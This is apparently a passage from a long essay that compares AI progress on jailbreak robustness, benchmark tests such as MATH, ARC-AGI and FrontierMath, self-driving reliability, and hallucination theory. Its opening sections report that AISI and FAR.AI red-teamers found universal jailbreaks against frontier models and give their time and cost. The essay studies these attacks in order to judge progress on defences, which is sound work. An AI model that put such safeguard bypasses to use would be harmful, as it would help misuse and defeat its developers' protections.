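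Spending has therefore made language models somewhat more robust, and weak demand may well be part of why image classifiers stayed vulnerable. But much of the money went on having a second model check the meaning of the user's request and of the answer, a defence with no good equivalent for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues count this as a new opportunity for defenders, since the changes to an altered picture were invisible and the output was only a label. Biology may also be unusually easy to guard. AISI suggests that a company can block a category of requests with less inconvenience to honest users when the category has few harmless uses. For both reasons, the same spending might have achieved much less on image classifiers.

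Rando and colleagues had anticipated the argument that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be generally true, but reply that average-case safety has improved while worst-case robustness barely has. Their reply is stronger against ordinary benchmark scores than against AISI's figures, because AISI's experts were deliberately searching for the worst case and took 40 times as long to find it. Both systems still failed by the usual worst-case standard, under which a defence that lasts seven hours counts no more than one that lasts ten minutes.

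They also doubt that layers of safeguards around a model are enough. They agree that the layers protect users, but say outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. AISI ran into this difficulty in 2026. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every forbidden cyberattack request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the earlier seven, but the subjects differ, so the two figures don't show whether progress has stopped.

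In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques on each of four leading models and found universal jailbreaks for two of them. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one this way would cost more than $14,200 for either model. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

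A more determined search for attacks can still succeed. The security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI says it has since dealt with those particular attacks. More determined searches also broke several image defences that had done well against AutoAttack.

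A proof published by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, suggests that this will continue. It shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them, but it doesn't show how to find that prompt, which might be extremely hard. Vassilev told Help Net Security that the goal should therefore be economic, to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Companies would keep searching for attacks themselves, fix the weaknesses they found, and prepare to limit the damage from attacks they missed.

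Whether today's costs are high enough to deter attacks depends on the attacker. If an expert charges $200 an hour, seven hours of work cost $1,400, which would put off a bored teenager but not a criminal gang. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its own experts. But whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it and share it, so the cost of each misuse falls until the company notices and fixes the fault. Companies that publish their models' parameters can't fix the copies that people already have.

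The effort needed to break a model can also fall. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert labour spent on past attacks may be a poor guide to the effort future ones will need. Davies said that his team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and that defenders were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

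A forecast that jailbreaks will be "solved" by some date therefore needs to specify an attacker and a budget. On biological misuse, the best-defended systems might already withstand an amateur working alone for an evening, but no system that AISI has reported on can withstand a skilled team for a week.

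## Abilities declared out of reach that models soon gained

Language models have become harder to jailbreak only slowly, and skilled attackers still succeed. Over the same years, models gained several abilities that researchers had described as far off, and optimists cite these gains as evidence. Four of them are well documented, because in each case someone published a test that models failed, and others then published scores until models passed it.

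### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if the last word is "small", they take "it" to mean the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs like this, which he called *Winograd schemas* after Terry Winograd, who wrote the first one in 1972. A program that always picks the first noun scores 50%, while people score about 95%. Levesque thought a machine would need common sense to match people.

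In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a history of the test by several people who had built or promoted it, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall that the task seemed far beyond the technology of the time. But in 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force methods and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy said that same year that it was probably the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources.

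The only formal contest took place in 2016. The best of six systems got 58% on 60 similar problems, and most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan (a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted) and his co-authors reached 72.5% on the main collection of schemas. Another team reached 90.1% that November with a model that *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) identifies as RoBERTa. Both teams took a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and trained it further on problems of the same kind, without writing any rules about trophies or suitcases.

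### The MATH problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested models on problems from high-school competitions and found that making them bigger seemed to help very little. The dataset has 12,500 problems. One asks how many different pairs you can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). The paper's best model solved 6.9% of the test problems. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, solved 5.2%, though it lacked the same extra training in mathematics. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

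Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. They concluded that the test called for new algorithms, because bigger versions of existing models would not solve it in the foreseeable future. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, then commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters. Their median for 2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%, although the platform made it hard to enter a wider one. The high figure surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress.

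The forecast was much too low. Google's Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 97.3% on a sample of 500 of the problems.

Two changes in method produced most of the improvement. The first was having models write out their working before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried this in 2021, and it lowered scores. The second was training models on their own attempts. According to Carlini, DeepSeek made R1 by giving an existing model many hard problems, then training it to do more of what it had done when its answer was right and less of what it had done when its answer was wrong. This requires answers that a program can check. Mathematics has many of them, which Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even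 you* gives as one reason AI has improved so quickly in the subject.

So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger copies of the same model would not be enough, but the new methods arrived within 15 months. This counts slightly against the optimists' argument, which gives most of the credit to scale, though neither method was specific to this test and both work better in larger models.

The MATH episode is also a reason to distrust Bartoldson and colleagues' projection of 10³⁰ operations for image classifiers, since new methods overturned a similar extrapolation. Their figure is better supported, because it rests on far more training runs than the MATH estimate did. The new methods for MATH also came quickly, whereas adversarial training has been the best defence for image classifiers since 2017.

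### ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so knowing facts is little help. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, people considered the test nearly insurmountable for years.

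ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that each puzzle was solved by at least two human testers. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system built by the company Poetiq around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. By July 2026 the best score was above 90%.

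Poetiq's system uses what ARC Prize (2025) calls a *refinement loop*. The model writes a short program to carry out the puzzle's rule, and the system runs the program on the example grids. If the result is wrong, the model revises the program and tries again. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $30. It works because every puzzle comes with solved examples, so the system can check its rule before it answers.

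In this case ARC Prize, which ran the test, expected models to beat it. It wrote in December 2025 that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on puzzles of this kind, but that solving them cheaply still required new ideas. The winning entry in its own competition, which limits computing costs, scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The non-profit Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, commissioned the fourth test from professional mathematicians. Its Tier 4 consisted of 50 unpublished research-level problems, the hardest of which could take a specialist several days. Bartosz Naskręcki, a contributor, told Research in Poland (2025) that he made his answer a very large number so that a model could not guess it by chance.

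*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best model on FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%, and most other leading models scored zero. By October OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had reached 13%. Late that month, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%, and about a 10% chance that it would be above 50%. That forecast covered only two months, so the next year's gains don't count against it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

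| Test | Early score | Score at closure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 58% (2016) | 90.1% (November 2019) | a little over 3 years |
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 97.3% on a sample (January 2025) | just under 4 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | above 90% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

The last column is a poor guide to how long an ability takes to acquire. Winograd schemas were already five years old when the contest took place. Scores on the newer tests began near zero partly because the makers wanted tasks that models at the time would fail. At a meeting for Tier 4 authors, Epoch AI had the judges who awarded the prize for best problem consider, among other things, how long each problem would remain unsolved by AI.

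The four cases were also chosen because the gaps closed, so they can't show how often gaps close. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave about 2021 as the most likely date for a machine that folds laundry as well as the best people. When the writer Scott Alexander checked the predictions several years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, he found that no machine could do it yet.

### The limits that Carlini drew

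Carlini was wrong about language models in the same years that he was breaking defences for image classifiers. In talks between 2018 and 2021, he treated language models as fun toys with no practical use. He kept this view even after Google produced a model that could explain jokes.

Around 2021 he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word would never give it an internal picture of the world, so that it would remain a simple statistical predictor. Models have since gone far past anything he expected. In March 2025 he listed four more limits that a sceptic might believe in, three of which he thought were already partly wrong:

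- Models can't learn from a few examples. But o3 had solved puzzles from the first ARC test with fewer than four examples each, at great expense.
- Models can't do better than the data they learned from. But researchers had trained models on chess games up to a low skill level, and the models then played better than any of those games.
- Models can only reason a fixed number of steps ahead. But a model that writes out its working can take as many steps as it has room for.
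- Models can't produce new knowledge. Carlini thought this was perhaps the last barrier that might hold, though he found it hard to define, since most new ideas combine old ones.

The last limit now looks doubtful too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, though this is a company's claim about its own product. Carlini also disclosed that he was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote his list, but that doesn't affect whether models passed the earlier limits.

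He gave a 70% chance that, within a year or two, models would solve any set of simple tasks that a sceptic was confident they could not. Sceptics who claim that models can never do something are in a weak position, because one success refutes them. In robustness, one failure refutes a claim of success, and an attacker can keep looking for one. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two records, even if the underlying problems were equally hard.

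### When a saturated benchmark is not a closed gap

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which of them is better. Saturation shows that models have gained the ability people cared about only if doing well on the benchmark's questions requires that ability.

High scores on Winograd schemas didn't show that models had gained common sense. Paul Trichelair and co-authors found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set gave the answer away through common associations between words. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because roofs get repaired and trees don't, without understanding what happened. When Yanai Elazar and co-authors corrected for this and other weaknesses, including the leak of relevant material into training data,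 scores dropped significantly. The schemas also covered only some kinds of common sense, and only one involved reasoning about what other people know or believe.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that common sense was still one of the major challenges for AI. Their examples of failure come from models that are now several years old, and Elazar's experiments used models trained specially for the task, so we can't learn much about current systems from either. Their more lasting point is about method, because they had assumed that a machine would need common sense to understand pronouns just as people use it to do so.

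Models can also become familiar with a fixed set of questions. ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles secret, which stops companies from training on them directly. But Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a puzzle. Those are the correct codes for ARC colours, and ARC Prize's instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize inferred that the training data contained a lot of ARC material and that the public puzzles were similar enough to the secret ones to help. It believes this has inflated scores on its first two tests, by accident or on purpose, but it can't say by how much.

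FrontierMath was open to a similar suspicion, because OpenAI paid for it and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides some reassurance. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the other 28 (about 11%), whereas cheating would produce a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had seen. The numbers are small, though, and they concern a model from 2025.

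Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 faulty Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Such errors usually make models look worse than they are, since a wrong answer key marks a correct solution as a mistake. Some of the rise in scores between 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from better questions.

A high score can also hide unreliability. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, so each run missed two problems that the other solved. AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem only in the sense that at least one model has solved each problem at least once. None of the four tests involved an opponent, so they measured only average-case performance.

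Models probably gained these abilities quickly mainly because the answers could be checked. ARC Prize argued in 2025 that AI could reliably take over a task, with no new science, if the model had enough knowledge of the subject and the task gave a signal showing whether an attempt had worked. Mathematics and grid puzzles give that signal. A company can use it to train a model on millions of attempts, and a refinement loop can use it to catch mistakes before the model answers. Many other tasks have no such signal, or give it only months later, so these quick gains are weak evidence about how long models will take to learn them.

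Even when models have gained an ability, a new test can show that they still lag behind people. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games with no instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

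Six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games and 99.9% with another version. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions, so the model can build on its earlier work. The lower score is better for comparing companies. The higher one may be closer to what a customer would get, since OpenAI showed in July that the same two features tripled an earlier model's score. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

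ARC Prize does not regard this as human-level AI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organization points out that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike real life. Chollet has proposed a stricter standard, under which human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Such tasks are becoming harder to find. AI took about five years to beat the first ARC test and little more than one to beat the second.

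Epoch has already replaced Tier 4 with 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). A model's failure on these doesn't show a capability gap, because people haven't solved them either.

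## Self-driving cars and the slow gain of reliability

Solving 98 problems out of 100 is enough to beat a mathematics benchmark, but nobody would allow a car on the road if it crashed on two trips out of 100. Driving is therefore a different kind of precedent from the four tests, though it hasn't stalled as robust image classification has. Cars could drive themselves impressively well for years before any company was willing to remove the driver, and companies then did so only in certain places.

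### From a desert race to paying passengers

The earliest demonstrations are about forty years old. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, pointed out in an October 2025 interview with Patel that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody on board. The best entry travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. Two years later, six completed a contest on the streets of a disused air base, obeying traffic rules and driving among other moving cars.

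Google began its own project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Karpathy remembers a Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 in which the car drove perfectly, and he thought at the time that the product was very close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

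People close to the technology had expected it sooner:

| Forecast | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015: his team aims to ensure that his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | about 2019 | Waymo began offering accounts to teenagers in Phoenix in 2025 |
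| Ford, August 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the start-up building its system, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

All four were too early, but they are famous partly because they were wrong, and people who expected a long wait got less attention. They also set different standards. Brin predicted only that ordinary people would be able to use the cars, and he was about three years too early. Urmson wanted the cars to replace driving altogether for a teenager, which has happened only in some places. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo now accepts riders aged 13 to 17 in eight cities.

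Extrapolating from real growth also misled people. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* suggested that at this rate it could well reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 Waymo reported over half a million, which means weekly rides had roughly doubled in a year and a half after growing 25-fold in the previous two years.

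### How the cars compare with human drivers

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

The main peer-reviewed evidence on safety is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's researchers compared the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal government with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).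 None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

Waymo has since published results for 271.3 million miles through June 2026, using much the same method. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The advantage has been stable: *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that an early study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. Americans die on the roads a little over once per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have had only three or four fatal crashes.

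These figures come from Waymo itself, so the independent IIHS study is a useful check. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The results are based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. But people leave about half of all crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look better than they are. The early 7.1-million-mile study also found a smaller reduction in police-reported crashes (55%) than in injury crashes, so Waymo's advantage is probably smaller for minor collisions.

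### Closing the gap by narrowing the domain

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in the areas they serve, so by that standard the gap has closed. Karpathy uses a much stricter standard, that people no longer need a driving licence, and by that standard he said the end was "not near yet". Engineers similarly distinguish *Level 4* cars, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving under certain conditions, from *Level 5* cars, which would do so under all conditions and do not exist.

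A company can make its self-driving cars more reliable without changing the software by restricting the conditions they drive in. In an invented example, 95% of the trips people want are easy, with one failure in 100,000 trips, and the other 5% involve snow or unmapped roads, with one failure in 100. Over all trips, the car fails about once in 2,000. If the company refuses the hard 5%, the car fails once in 100,000, about fifty times less often. The company can then add harder conditions when it is ready. Waymo expanded this way, first city by city and then within cities. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

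Other measures helped. Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as cameras, so one kind of sensor can catch what another misses. Karpathy attributes Waymo's early start to its many sensors, though he thinks Tesla's camera-based approach will spread more easily. In unclear situations, Waymo's cars can contact a remote worker. Waymo says these workers give guidance while the car keeps control. Karpathy suspects people are more involved than passengers realise, but he admitted that he knew nothing about Waymo's specifics. The company also spent years collecting examples of rare situations. By January 2020 its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person at the wheel, and far more in simulation.

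Rare situations still cause trouble, especially where Waymo has expanded the conditions its cars drive in. It began carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

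According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's motor vehicle department noted that this had happened even after corrective measures. Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed stopped school buses, and had paused service in Georgia and Texas when cars drove into flooded streets. These incidents don't contradict the safety figures, since the human benchmark excludes freeways and the Route 101 incident caused no collision. But even if a fleet is safer than human drivers on average, its cars can all fail in the same situations because they run much the same software.

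### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long wait with what he calls the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He argues that "Every single nine is the same amount of work", and that a good demonstration shows only the first. The table applies these success rates to half a million trips, about a week of Waymo's service, and assumes that failures are independent.

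| Success rate per trip | Failures in 500,000 trips | Chance of 10 trips in a row without failure | Chance of 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 500 | 99% | 90% |

Each added nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, but the second raises the success rate by nine percentage points and the third by less than one, so on a chart of success rates progress seems to stop. A forecaster who wants to know whether a gap has stalled should therefore look at the failure rate. By that measure, robust image classification has improved far more slowly than driving. The best failure rate under attack on CIFAR-10 roughly halved between 2018 and 2024, about a third of a nine in six years. Karpathy guessed that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there.

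Karpathy's guess implies between 1.7 and 2.5 years per nine. Patel said in the interview that a person makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles. If a typical trip is five miles, that is one trip in 80,000, or almost five nines. A car that starts with one nine needs about four more, which would take seven to ten years. Waymo took about six years to get from the ride Karpathy remembers to its Phoenix service, and about ten to reach four cities. The estimate is close to Waymo's timeline, but its inputs are weak, since the pace comes from Karpathy's recollection of a different company and the trip length is an assumption.

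Karpathy bases the rule on experience and did not measure it. One reason to expect each nine to take more work than the last is that engineers need ten times as much driving to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 trips as one that happens once in 100. The work per nine could still stay constant if the fleet grows quickly, or if engineers can recreate rare situations in simulation.

### Whether software agents can go faster

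People have applied the lesson of self-driving cars to language models for years. In November 2022 an essay on the blog Nintil predicted that AI would "get close, but we'll remain far", as had happened with cars. It applied the same kind of arithmetic to video. A two-hour film has about 172,000 frames, so a 90% chance of getting them all right requires more than 99.9999% reliability per frame. However, Waymo had already been running its driverless service in Phoenix for two years by then, and the service now carries many times more people. A forecaster who considered self-driving cars a stalled technology in 2022 would have to revise that view today.

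The main objection is that an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, is much easier to improve than a car. Patel suggested that much of the decade went into teaching cars to recognise what they saw and respond sensibly to the unfamiliar, which current models can already do to some extent. Giving an agent a new kind of work might then be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. He also argued that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", but he wasn't sure about the first point, because models still have many gaps.

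Developers can also test agents far more cheaply than cars. They can run a coding agent on the same task a thousand times overnight in a copy of the software, then train it on the failures without hurting anyone. Users can retry failed tasks too, whereas a car can't take a junction again after a crash. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its attempts are independent and a test reliably detects failures, two attempts give a 99% chance of success and three give 99.9%.

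The calculation works only if the failures are independent and the test catches them all. If the agent always fails on a particular 5% of tasks, rerunning it cannot raise its success rate above 95%. The three cars that drove into the same closure may have shared a failure in this way. Some actions, such as sending an email, are also hard to undo.

Karpathy thinks serious programming can be as unforgiving as driving, since one mistake can expose the personal records of millions of people. He added that software engineering covers far more kinds of situation than driving. Patel noted that even if an agent made only one bad mistake per seven years' worth of human work, the mistake would happen much sooner than that because agents write code so quickly.

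Companies can narrow the domain for agents as Waymo did for cars, by starting with tasks that have good tests and reversible steps, and by passing doubtful cases to a person. That would probably bring useful agents to some kinds of work years before others. Khoja and Hiscott expressed their confidence in ordinary engineering partly in reply to Karpathy, who had put human-level AI about a decade away. But much of what Waymo did after 2014 was ordinary engineering, so even if Khoja and Hiscott are right that the remaining work is of that kind, it could still take a long time.

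## Hallucination in language models

Of the three open gaps, hallucination is the easiest one on which to check Khoja and Hiscott's confidence in ordinary engineering, because researchers have a fairly detailed account of its causes and public tests have measured it across several generations of models.

Much of this account comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

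### Why a model trained on true text still makes things up

Engineers train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, producing a *base model*. During *post-training*, engineers turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers they like. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces hallucinations and that post-training, as companies now practise it, leaves many of them in place.

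Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods in the training text, but a well-trained base model would state falsehoods even if all of that text were true. The proof relates writing true statements to judging whether a statement is true. A model that wrote only true statements could also tell true statements from false ones, because it would give the true ones a higher probability. So if true and false statements are hard to tell apart in some subject, the model must write some falsehoods about it.

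To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge. Every language model gives each possible statement a probability. The judge labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Its test is a mixture, half of it true statements of the kind found in the training text and half false ones chosen at random. They then prove that:

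$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the judge labels wrongly. |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and the last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance. For a language model, δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining optimizes text prediction, which pushes δ towards zero, because if the two differed, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering all those probabilities together.

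The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, the model has given each of them a tiny probability. Suppose these rejected statements make up 20% of real text. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to everything below the judge's cut-off. The rejected true statements get almost none of that 20%, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

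An invented person who appears nowhere in the training text has 365 possible birthdays, one true and 364 false. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong about half of the mixture. By the formula, the model's error rate is at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364 wrong dates out of 365, is also 99.7%.

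Real training text mentions some people thousands of times and others once or never. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will need a fact that was not in its training text. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions concern people who come up only once, then the next birthday in fresh text has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone whose birthday was not in the training text. The model can only guess such birthdays, so it will get roughly 20% of all birthdays wrong.

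The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%, which come to about two percentage points for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples. The bound still holds when the training text contains many people saying "I don't know".

The theory fits several observations. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because the training text repeats it so often. But they are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though most titles should appear more than once, since authors publicise their work in many places. Kalai and colleagues think this happens because a neural network stores exact titles less reliably than a database would. Poor representation also explains a failure at counting letters. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, when there is only one. It processes the word as four chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather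 than as individual letters. The company's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and gets the right answer.

In an earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, from 2024, a hallucination is any statement that could not have come from the training source, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 theorem separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training source contains no errors.

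### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to *abstain*, meaning to decline to answer or say it doesn't know, when it would only be guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame the shortage of abstentions on the benchmarks that companies use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model would score one mark on average by guessing 365 unknown birthdays and none by saying it didn't know them.

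They propose a penalty for wrong answers, printed in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the test demands. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

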